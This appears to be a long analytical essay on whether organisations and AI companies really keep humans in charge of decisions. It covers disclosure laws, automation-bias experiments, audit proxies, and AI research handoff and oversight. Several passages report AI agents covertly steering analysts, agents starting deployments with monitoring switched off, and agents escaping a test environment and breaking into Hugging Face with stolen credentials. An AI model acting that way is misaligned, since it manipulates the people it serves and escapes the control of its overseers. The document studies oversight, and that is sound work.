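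A 2023 California law told the state's technology department to list the state's high-risk automated decision systems. The department asked nearly 200 state bodies, and CalMatters reported in 2025 that none had declared any. Yet the prison system used software to score how likely people were to reoffend, and the unemployment agency had used a fraud-scoring tool that wrongly held up hundreds of thousands of claims. The agencies had to judge for themselves whether software assisted or replaced human discretion enough to count, and they answered much as New York's employers had.

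New York City also has a law on its own agencies' tools, Local Law 35. According to City & State (2026), a spokesperson said the 2026 report under that law listed a record number of tools, but the city still relies on agencies to report what they use. When the Comptroller audited state agencies in 2025, the Office for the Aging first replied that it had not known about the state's AI policy, and that the policy didn't cover its use of AI anyway.

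### Colorado, California and Australia

Colorado passed the broadest American law on AI decisions in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. Byte Back (2026) reports that the governor signed a much narrower replacement on 14 May 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. ArentFox Schiff explains in *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* that the new law drops the general duty of care and the yearly impact assessments but keeps duties to disclose and to keep records.

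The surviving provisions may be more useful for detecting delegation. Employers and others who use covered tools must give notice that they use them. CFO Dive reports that if a tool "materially influenced" a decision that went against someone, the organisation must describe the tool's role to that person within 30 days. A rejected applicant therefore gets a statement about her own case without having to ask, at a time when she has a reason to read it. But the organisation must still decide whether the tool materially influenced the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, so the applicant could not sue under it herself.

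California's privacy agency adopted rules in 2025 that businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. Before using software for a significant decision about someone, such as whether to offer them a job or a loan, a business must tell them and, in many cases, let them opt out. The person can also ask how the software reached its result. The rules cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisions. They don't apply if someone who can interpret the output and has the authority to change the decision reviews that output along with other relevant information. A firm whose managers merely approve what the software suggests should send the notice, but sending it would amount to admitting that the managers don't really review the decisions.

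A lighter duty begins in Australia on 10 December 2026. According to Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making*, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies the kinds of personal information their programs use, the kinds of decisions that programs make alone, and the kinds in which a program does something "substantially and directly related" to the decision. The duty covers only decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* notes that it applies to every such decision made from that date, even if the organisation collected the data earlier.

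Separating decisions that software makes alone from those it helps with is a good idea, because an organisation has to commit to one or the other. But a privacy policy describes kinds of decisions, so someone refused a loan would learn only that her lender uses a program for loans. Few people read these policies. The most important reader may be the privacy regulator, which has already been running what Lander & Rogers' *Australian Privacy Law Update* calls a "compliance sweep" of them. The regulator can find policies that lack the new section this way, but it would have to look inside an organisation to find out whether its policy is wrong.

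### Is a false entry better than silence?

Critics argue that self-reporting reveals AI use only by honest organisations, and most of the evidence so far supports them. New York's published audits were few and suspiciously favourable, and the Dutch and Californian agencies left out most or all of their systems. Disclosure may even harm honest organisations, since people trust others less after learning that they used AI.

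The usual reply is that a company with a duty to disclose has to lie to conceal its use of AI. A regulator can punish it for filing a false statement, whereas a company that says nothing about its software may have broken no rule. A filed statement is also a claim that employees can contradict and lawyers can test.

Lawsuits provide some support for this reply. UnitedHealth's and Cigna's promises of human review gave patients something to sue over, as a false register entry would, though the companies did not write them for a register. The law that authorised SyRI likewise gave Dutch campaigners something to challenge. These cases show that a written statement helps people go to court. There is much less evidence that anyone faces consequences for a false one, and neither insurer's case has reached a verdict.

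The size of the penalty matters because false entries would rarely come to light. If hidden delegation saves a company $1 million a year, and a leak or lawsuit has a 5% chance of exposing it each year, the company gains from lying unless the penalty for each year of lying exceeds $20 million. Penalties under Colorado's law could reach that sum with a thousand violations, if courts count each rejected applicant separately. New York's maximum penalty for a single continuing violation would take more than 36 years to add up to $20 million.

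A register may also raise the 5% slightly. Whoever fills in the form must ask colleagues what the software does, so more people find out. An employee who would not have leaked a spreadsheet because it seemed like ordinary business might leak it after seeing her employer publicly deny what it shows. This is plausible, but none of the studies of registers has tested it.

The reply works only if the entry can be false. New York employers who post nothing aren't lying, because they can say they judged that the law didn't cover the tool. A company can also make a disclosure too vague to be false, such as that it "may use automated tools" in any decision. Such a disclosure satisfies a careless regulator but commits the company to nothing, much like the statement that appeared word for word in 95 ICLR papers.

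Factual questions would leave insurers less room for interpretation, because they wouldn't have to decide whether software "substantially" replaced a doctor. A form could ask which program an insurer uses on claims, who sold it, how many claims it handled last year, and in how many of those the final decision differed from its recommendation. Anyone with the insurer's invoices and system logs could check most of the answers, and a former employee would know where to find those records. Even complete and true answers would not show whether the doctors had read the files, but a regulator would have a very good reason to ask if an insurer reported 12 disagreements in 300,000 claims.

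## What can be checked when the decision itself cannot be seen?

An insurer that reports 12 disagreements between its doctors and its software in 300,000 claims can also produce 300,000 doctors' signatures. Recent experiments suggest that people often approve what software recommends without thinking for themselves, so the signatures may not be good evidence that the doctors reviewed the claims.

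### Experts who followed a coin

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, warn in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that a person who authorises a decision may not have made it. They cite a trial in which people went along with an AI agent's secretly assigned preference 86% of the time.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) describes a trial published in October 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Fifty professional analysts used a Claude agent to study an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative. Each analyst had to recommend expanding or ending the programme, and along the way had to make four choices of method, each between two defensible options. Turner (2026) lists the four choices in *AI advice and expert judgment*. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit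 of operating cost.

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each choice, and the analysts did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered and give way if the data clearly pointed the other way.

If the agent had made no difference, the analysts would have matched the coin 50% of the time. An option was 72 percentage points more popular when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned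 the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The result for the final recommendation is less clear, because the 17-point shift from the agent's lean on that question was not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, however, the coin flips for the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, adds that the task was fairly neutral and low-stakes, and suspects that people give way more easily when a task matters less to them.

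Following the agent may also have been sensible. Eleven other analysts chose to work without AI, according to the Chinese news site 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026). Another Chinese report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), found serious flaws in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. Such a small, self-selected group makes a poor comparison, but the gap is wide. If the gap is real, the agent improved the analysts' work while determining most of their choices, so good work does not prove that a person made the decisions.

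People also follow advice that is plainly worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about money or personal problems. Advisers that covertly promoted an inferior option multiplied the odds of people preferring it by roughly five to eight, and at least three quarters of participants still called those advisers helpful. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an older flight simulator study in which an automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, three quarters of the pilots using that checklist shut the engine down, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

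But advice does not always change decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody, and neither kind of advice changed how much they chose to give. Most people probably have settled views about giving away their own money. A doctor reviewing her fortieth claim of the day, about a patient she will never meet, seems more like the analysts.

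### Why better software can mean less checking

These results might suggest that careless reviewers need training. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show that a perfectly rational worker can stop checking too. In a simplified version of their model, a doctor checks a recommendation only if

error rate × chance of spotting an error × value to her of catching it > effort of checking.

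Suppose checking a claim costs her 1, reveals 90% of errors, and earns her 20 whenever it catches one. If the software errs in 10% of claims, checking earns her 1.8 on average, which is more than it costs, so she checks and 1% of claims end up wrong. If a new version errs in only 2% of claims, checking earns her only 0.36 on average, so she stops. The insurer then gets 2% of claims wrong, twice as many as before, even though the software makes one-fifth as many errors.

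The doctor's bonus for catching errors is too small here, since the patient bears most of the harm. An insurer could raise the bonus, but would first have to know which doctors catch errors.

### The case against relying on human overseers

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, wrote the best-known critique of human-oversight rules, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and found two faults. People mostly cannot do what the policies ask, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. As a result, the policies legitimize flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff. Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the plan.

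*Nirvana AI Governance* (2025), which cites Green, objects to a different step in the argument for human oversight. It argues that AI's mistakes alone don't justify putting a person in charge, because people make mistakes too. On this view, a regulator should compare the doctor with the software before requiring either.

A more hopeful view is that oversight fails because organisations design it badly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists remedies, including making reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's recommendation, asking them to explain agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of the cases where they agree. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest tools that deliberately add friction to make reviewers stop and reflect.

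I find Green's demand for evidence hard to dispute, and an insurer could gather evidence about the remedies. The comparison with human error matters less if the norm's purpose is to have somebody to hold responsible. But in that case the doctor needs the capacity and authority to contest the recommendation, as *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues.

### What American states require

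Other states have bans similar to California's ban on denials by software, but their wording differs in ways that affect enforcement. Nebraska's Legislative Bill 77 prohibits using AI as the sole basis for a denial on grounds of medical necessity. Texas's Senate Bill 815 bars reviewers from using an automated system to make such a decision "wholly or partly". Arizona's House Bill 2175 requires a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

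An insurer can argue that almost any signature satisfies a "sole basis" test. The Texas wording prevents that argument but leaves unclear when a recommendation becomes part of the decision. Arizona's wording comes closest to the restraint norm, because a doctor who signs denials without reading them has plainly violated it. Violations of it are also the hardest to prove, because independence is a fact about the doctor's thinking. None of these laws sets a minimum time per claim or requires a test of whether doctors catch mistakes.

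Public insurance has the same gap. In Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, patients and regulators often cannot see whether meaningful human oversight took place, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026), which proposes audit teams led by nurses. Those teams would still have to decide what to look at. There are six main proxies:

| Proxy | What it measures | Who could collect it | How a firm could game it |
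|---|---|---|---|
| Caseload per reviewer | The most time doctors could have spent | A regulator, from payroll and claim counts | List doctors who rarely review |
| Time per case | How long each file was open | The insurer, or an inspector with access to its system | Leave files open |
| Override rate | How often doctors reject the recommendation | The insurer, reporting to a regulator | Overrule a few cheap denials |
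| Tamper-resistant log | What a doctor opened, and when | The insurer, with a regulator holding the seals | Click through pages unread |
| Unaided explanation | Whether the doctor understands the case | An auditor or appeal body | Rehearse the software's reasons |
| Seeded-flaw test | The share of known errors that reviewers catch | A regulator or outside tester | Choose easy errors or warn the doctors |

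### What 96 seconds can show

Checking caseload requires the least cooperation from the organization. Suppose our insurer handles 60,000 claims a month and employs ten doctors who each work 160 hours. Their combined 1,600 hours allow an average of 96 seconds per claim.

If a careful review takes eight minutes, the ten doctors can carefully review at most 12,000 claims a month, and fewer once meetings and breaks are counted. An insurer that says the doctors review all 60,000 that carefully is wrong, and the regulator can establish this without visiting its offices.

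A regulator can't tell from the average which claims went unread. The doctors might spend 10 seconds on each of 54,000 simple claims and 14.5 minutes on each of the other 6,000, which also averages 96 seconds. A низкий average also doesn't prove that anything is wrong. If the software approves 54,000 claims without a doctor, as California's law appears to allow, and sends only the 6,000 proposed denials for review, the doctors have 16 minutes for each. A regulator therefore has to ask how many claims reach a doctor, and for what purpose. Even 16 minutes per denial proves only that the doctors had time to read the files.

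The United States already limits caseloads for another kind of work that nobody can observe directly. Federal laboratory rules let a technician examine no more than 100 cervical smear slides by eye in 24 hours. Laboratories must also re-examine at least 10% of the cases their technicians pass as normal, which is an audit of agreements. A firm could keep its average caseload under such a cap by hiring part-time doctors who sign very little, so a regulator would want the count for each doctor.

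A caseload too large to review properly also changes who is at fault. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish automation bias, which is following software despite contrary evidence, from errors that arise because nobody had time to look. Their example is Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to list possible targets in Gaza. Analysts reportedly sometimes spent only a few seconds on a target. Jovchevski and colleagues regard such cases as misuse of the system, not bias in the analysts.

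Timing each case is more precise than using an average, and very short times are strong evidence, as Cigna's 1.2 seconds were. Moderate times are much harder to interpret. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns court staff who check whether a plaintiff can win automatically because the defendant never responded. They typically spend about four minutes on a case, but the researchers gave inexperienced volunteers ten. The study's website recorded the time spent on each legal requirement, so detailed timing is easy to collect. Before an insurance regulator could say what was too fast, it would have to time doctors known to be reading the same kinds of claim carefully.

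### Why doctors who never disagree may be doing their job

If doctors overrule the software in only 1% of claims, they may be signing without reading, or they may be reviewing carefully and the software may be wrong only about that often. The rate of agreement can't show which is true, although courts have used near-total agreement as evidence, for example in the German credit-scoring case.

Take two insurers whose doctors never overrule a correct recommendation, and who catch 90% of the errors in any file they read:

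| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are wrong | 1.1% | 11% |
| Files the doctors read | 100% | 10% |
| Override rate | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 0.11% | 10% |
| Seeded flaws caught | 90% | 9% |

With 60,000 claims a month, about 66 wrong decisions get past A's doctors and about 6,000 get past B's. Their override rates are identical.

The rate can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research on judges in Kentucky who first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their old habits. An insurer can also make its rate look better by having its doctors reverse some denials of cheap treatments. The rate is most useful alongside an independent estimate of how often the software is wrong.

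A tester can provide the missing comparison by seeding flaws, which means slipping in claims with recommendations known to be wrong, such as a denial for lack of a test result that is on page three of the file. Insurer A's doctors catch 90% of these. Insurer B's doctors catch 9%, because they open only one file in ten. On the earlier measure of detectability, the override rate scores zero for telling A's doctors from B's, while a single seeded claim scores about 7.3.

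A tester needs only a few planted mistakes to detect a difference this large. Suppose each doctor gets ten, and anyone who catches fewer than five faces further questions. A doctor who reads everything would fail about once in 7,000 tests, and one who reads a tenth of the files would pass about once in 1,000. The test would add 100 claims across the whole insurer. The tester should use fictional patients or intercept the decisions, so that no real patient gets a letter based on a planted mistake.

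### Fake weapons and secret samples

Airports face the same difficulty as insurers that use accurate software. Almost every bag is harmless, so a screener who waved them all through would rarely be wrong. Pistillo and colleagues, who propose seeded flaws for AI companies, point out that the US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images and measures how often the screeners notice them. Clinical laboratories must test samples whose correct results they don't know, alongside patients' samples, or face sanctions.

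Both schemes depend on people treating the test like ordinary work. Reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues expect the results to overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work. Laboratories could cheat by sending the sample to a better laboratory, which American law forbids. An insurer could cheat by telling doctors which claims are fake, or by planting only absurd errors. The regulator or an outside tester should therefore write the fake claims, vary them and insert them without notice.

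A harder problem is that a doctor can catch the planted errors without using her own judgement. She could paste each file into a second AI system, ask whether the recommendation is wrong and copy its answer. She would catch more errors as these systems improve. A high score therefore shows that the insurer's process finds errors, which is what patients mainly need, but not that a person found them. A low score is still good evidence of rubber-stamping, unless the planted errors were unreasonably subtle.

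Seeded flaws also work only when there is a right answer, and good doctors may disagree about whether a patient needs a fourth week of rehabilitation. The analysts in Anthropic's trial faced choices of this kind, so seeded flaws could not have shown how far they deferred. The trial suggests another test, in which a tester sets the recommendations on fictional borderline claims by coin flip and checks whether the doctors' decisions follow them. If doctors denied 80% of the claims when the software recommended denial and 20% when it recommended approval, the software would be settling most of the decisions, however carefully the doctors had read the files.

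### Logs and explanations

A log can record when a doctor opened each document and when the recommendation appeared. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks the match with every later one and makes the tampering visible. If the insurer sends the latest hash to the regulator each night, it can't rewrite the month's entries undetected after a complaint arrives. The sealed records proposed for weapons use the same idea.

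Federal health privacy rules already require American insurers to record activity in systems that hold patients' data, though they do not require the records to be tamper-resistant. Many insurers can therefore probably find out whether a doctor opened a file before refusing a claim.

The log is better evidence that she did not review the case than that she did. If it shows that she never opened the file, and she had no other copy, she did not review the case. If it shows that she opened every page, she may have read them or only clicked through. The log also misses whatever happens on her phone. Hashes protect entries only after the system has written them, so they won't reveal false data that an insurer fed in from the start.

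An auditor can learn more by asking the doctor to explain a denial using the patient's file, without seeing the software's output. Lawyers have a similar opportunity when they question an insurer's employees under oath.

As with oral examinations, a good explanation would show that she understands the case, but not that she made the decision. The analysts in Anthropic's trial remembered most of their decisions accurately, but gave the agent's reasons as their own. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents false listing prices. The estate agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as students' did. Most of the students admitted it, but the estate agents, whose experience gave them a more plausible explanation, largely denied it and pointed to the property and the neighbourhood.

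An insurer can avoid relying on such stories by hiding the software's recommendation on a random tenth of claims until the doctor has entered her own decision. If doctors refused 8% of those claims and 15% of the rest, the recommendations would be changing decisions, since the claims were assigned to the two groups at random. This comparison measures the software's influence on the doctors as a group. It can't show whether the software caused any one patient's denial, and it fails if doctors consult another AI system before entering their decisions.

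### When the proxy becomes the target

All of these measures work best before anyone has a reason to manipulate them. Suppose a regulator treats any denial signed within a minute as suspicious. At first, 90% of unread denials and 5% of carefully read ones are signed within a minute, which gives a detectability of about 15. Once doctors hear of the rule, those who don't read the files leave each one open while they answer email. Now only 6% of unread denials are signed within a minute, while the share of carefully read ones is still 5%, and detectability drops to 0.002.

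The regulator's statistics would improve just as they would if the doctors had started reading, with longer average review times and almost no suspicious denials. If this misled officials into no longer looking, or a court into accepting the times as proof of review, patients could be worse off than with no measure at all.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Harari, 2026) examined 17,930 turns of conversation with an AI agent that guided people through career decisions. The agent followed rules that were easy to check, such as a limit on reply length. It almost never followed its instruction to challenge people gently, and a missing challenge leaves no visible trace. Anyone who scored only reply length would have thought the agent followed its instructions well. A doctor under pressure has more reason than a chatbot to concentrate on the rules that are checked.

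Regulators can slow this down by using several proxies together and not announcing which one will trigger an inspection. Choosing measures that are hard to fake also helps. A doctor can leave a file open without reading it, but to catch seeded flaws she can't predict, she has to read the file or get another system to read it. If regulators used only one proxy, I would choose seeded flaws for that reason, with caseload as a simple first screen.

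### If the auditors use AI too

An auditor who spends half an hour on each of our insurer's 6,000 monthly denials would need 3,000 hours. AI could compare every denial with the patient's file much faster. It could flag denials that the file contradicts and reasons that are repeated word for word for very different patients. It could also write new seeded claims each month, so they would be harder to recognise.

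Giving checkers more records to read may produce more false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by AI overseers on compliance tasks in which the evidence of any error was always visible. Elaborate records of how the work was done led some overseers to confidently reject correct work, but did not make them miss errors. An insurer that documented its reviews thoroughly could therefore attract more suspicion than one that wrote down little.

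The auditor's AI may also share the insurer's blind spots. Wright quotes a warning from the Anthropic trial that apparent agreement may reflect a model's own leanings rather than independent judgement. If both sides use the same model, it may approve its own mistakes. An official who signs the AI's list of suspected breaches without reading the cases has also delegated her own decision to it.

Insurers can use the software that decides claims to hide that they have delegated the decisions. It can write a specific, plausible reason for each decision, citing the right page of the patient's file. This would remove repeated wording, one of the few clues in a large set of denial letters. A program could also open files in a sensible order and sign them after realistic delays.

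Whether AI helps the insurer or the auditor probably depends on who controls the evidence. AI makes concealment easier where the insurer writes the record, as it does with its reasons and review times. Concealment becomes harder where the auditor can compare that record with something the insurer can't alter, such as the hospital's copy of the patient's file or a planted claim that only the tester knows is false.

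## Could outsiders tell if an AI company let AI run its key decisions?

An auditor can check an insurer's account of a patient against the hospital's file, but an AI company usually holds the only records of its research. Outsiders have a stake in some of the company's decisions, such as whether a new model is safe enough to release.

Restraint should last when there are few actors, the gains from breaking it are small and breaches are visible. The leading AI companies meet only the first condition. They are few, with just six signing a safety accord with the White House in September 2026. But the gains could be enormous, because a company whose AI helps to build better AI may pull away from its rivals. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's expectation that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". Anthropic also concedes in *When AI builds itself* that visibility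 is low. Public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so outsiders need evidence from inside the companies.

It is also unclear what would count as a breach. According to Pistillo and colleagues, chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still make go/no-go decisions, such as whether to release a model. But the companies have not made clear which decisions they will reserve for humans however capable AI becomes. Anthropic has said it is considering "human review and approval of certain decisions", without saying which ones.

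### What it means for AI to lead

Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of AI research to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Companies can hand off the work, the review of the work, and the decisions about what to do next. They have gone further with the work and its review than with the decisions.

By August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from a six-level scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the fourth level, "AI collaborates", agents do large pieces of a task under close human direction. At the fifth, "AI leads", they complete most of the task from a general request, while people supervise and correct the work and approve the result. More than 90% of the work was at the fourth level or higher, but none of the work that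 Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at these numbers. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so Anthropic's measure of its reliance on Claude depends on Claude's own judgment. The rise from 1% to 26% is probably too large to be a grading error, but a task counts only once it crosses the line between two levels. If many tasks were just below that line in February, a modest change in how people worked could have produced much of the rise.

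The line between leading and full autonomy matters most for a norm of human decision-making, and it is the hardest to observe. If a researcher approved every result without reading it, her tasks would probably still count as fifth-level, because somebody had approved the results.

An average can also hide lines of research that AI runs almost alone. Suppose a company has 100 research projects with ten tasks each, and AI leads 260 of the 1,000 tasks. AI might lead two or three tasks in every project, with people doing much of the work in each. Or it might lead all ten tasks in 26 projects and none in the other 74. The company would report 26% in both cases, but in the second, those 26 projects could run from idea to result with people only approving the agents' work. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report levels for each category of task and to flag any line of research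 in which AI leads every step.

People already review very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Since the software flags only one or two transcripts in every thousand, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review about 0.0001% of the activity or less. They use 0.01% as a cautious upper limit. The share implied by OpenAI's published figures is between 0.001% and 0.01%. These percentages cover only dedicated safety reviews, not researchers' checks of their own agents' work. A low percentage also doesn't show that the review is bad, because nobody could read 50 million transcripts a week and the software picks out the most worrying ones. No company has published a test of its human reviewers, so it is unknown whether they catch what the software misses.

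### Why the last human steps cost the most

As AI speeds up the rest of the work, the steps that people keep take up a growing share of the time. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose an experiment takes 90 hours of work that AI could speed up and 10 hours of human decisions:

| Hours of other work | Hours of human decisions | Total | Speed-up from removing the human steps |
|---|---|---|---|
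| 90 | 10 | 100 | 1.1 times |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 11 times |

The people take the same time in every row, but removing them saves a tenth of the total time in the first row and more than nine tenths in the last. If a company's payoff rose in proportion to its speed, which is a crude assumption, g would be about 0.11, 1 and 10 in the three rows. With δ = 0.9, deterring the first gain takes a detection probability of about 1% per period, and the second takes 11%. Even certain detection would not deter the third, because it can only deter gains of up to 9.

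The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code. Pistillo and colleagues cite a later company figure that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Removing those waits would make a single session about five times as fast. The whole company would gain less, because one researcher can run several sessions at once and experiments also have to wait for computing power.

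The pressure to hand decisions to AI is weaker when those decisions come up rarely. If a company spends 25 weeks building a model and one week deciding whether to release it, skipping the human decision saves about 4% of the time. If AI cuts the building to three weeks, skipping the human decision saves 25%. That saving is tempting, but much less so than the saving from no longer having people approve each experiment. People could therefore keep control of releases for some time after they stop controlling research, although by then they might be approving models they had little part in designing.

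### What Apollo wants companies to report

Pistillo and colleagues propose that an American government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, write a common standard for reporting on handoff. Companies would report to the government in confidence, in the public safety reports that California and New York already require, or both. For decision-making, the main items are:

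- a list of the decisions that the company reserves for people, such as starting a large training run or deploying a model internally
- how much computing power agents may allocate to experiments without asking anyone
- every case in which an AI made a reserved decision anyway.

The list would help a norm the most, because nobody can now say exactly what would count as a company breaking its commitment. It is easy to write and would give employees and auditors something definite to check the company's practice against. It would also show who signs, but the signer may only be approving what an AI agent proposed, so Pistillo and colleagues would also test signers with deliberately planted flaws.

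Computing power is the easiest item to audit. A company has to set limits on how much each agent can use, and its data centres record what runs on them. An auditor with access to both could compare them. The limits would also help the auditor judge how much harm an agent could do, because one that can start only small experiments has fewer ways to cause harm than one that can start a training run.

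Reports of broken limits are the least reliable, because a company can report only what it notices. Pistillo and colleagues point out that OpenAI's agents have started deployments with monitoring switched off. An honest company with good monitoring might therefore report ten cases while a careless one reports none.

People can also lose control of a decision temporarily without anyone intending it. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report such delays. They also warn that a large incident could produce more flags than reviewers can handle. At 50 transcripts a week, reviewers would need almost two years to clear 5,000 flags, though a company would presumably bring in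 more people in an emergency.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, has done the most thorough outside check so far. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people interviewed around fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

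In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Readers can't check most of the reasoning because, as the report states at the start, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of how much computing power goes to safety was dropped midway through the project.

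Even so, the assessment exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the company's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Both versions may have been accurate, but a reader of the public one would have inferred a lower number. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

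The terms of access affect what an outsider can infer. An earlier, lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although Anthropic redacted nothing. If a company can veto a review, the public may never learn that an unfavourable one existed. In the November assessment, METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. This is a clear improvement, because a company can't redact a lot without the reviewer being able to tell the public.

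None of this establishes who makes the decisions at Anthropic. METR measured how fast research was moving, and a company could double its pace with people or AI in charge. Outsiders know that the companies use AI agents on a huge scale, and roughly what part the agents play, because the companies publish figures on both. METR has examined some of the data behind those figures. No outsider has tested whether the person who approves a release has exercised her own judgement.

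A model's release is public, so people can ask who approved it. But a company can use a model for its own research months before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, and someone who only follows launches would not know there had been a decision to make. METR did get the date on which each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff.

### Auditors by the end of December

All six signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire external auditors to monitor the safety of their models. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) lists the signatories as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each has until 31 December to hire its auditor and set up an internal team that also monitors model safety. The companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire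 auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, and Faisal reports no penalty for missing the date. Everyone will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, so most companies will probably hire one. Outsiders will find it much harder to see what the auditor gets to read. An auditor could also test a model's safety thoroughly without asking who approved its release, unless the January standards include that question.

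These auditors will work for the companies they examine, so they will be in the same position as the forest guards whom the users did not supervise. A company that can choose and replace its auditor has some influence over what the auditor writes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a more ambitious plan to embed evaluators from several organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the published measurements. Several evaluators are harder to influence than one, and they could disagree in public. How well the plan works will depend largely on whether the evaluators, like METR, have the right to say what the company redacted, and on whether they can report its refusals to answer.

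### Employees as witnesses

Leaks and former employees supplied the most direct evidence in the insurance cases, and an AI company's staff are similarly well placed to notice if people stop making its decisions. But events at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 show how uncertain their position is, even when they talk to an evaluator the company invited.

In July OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It brought in METR to investigate. OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides of the dispute.

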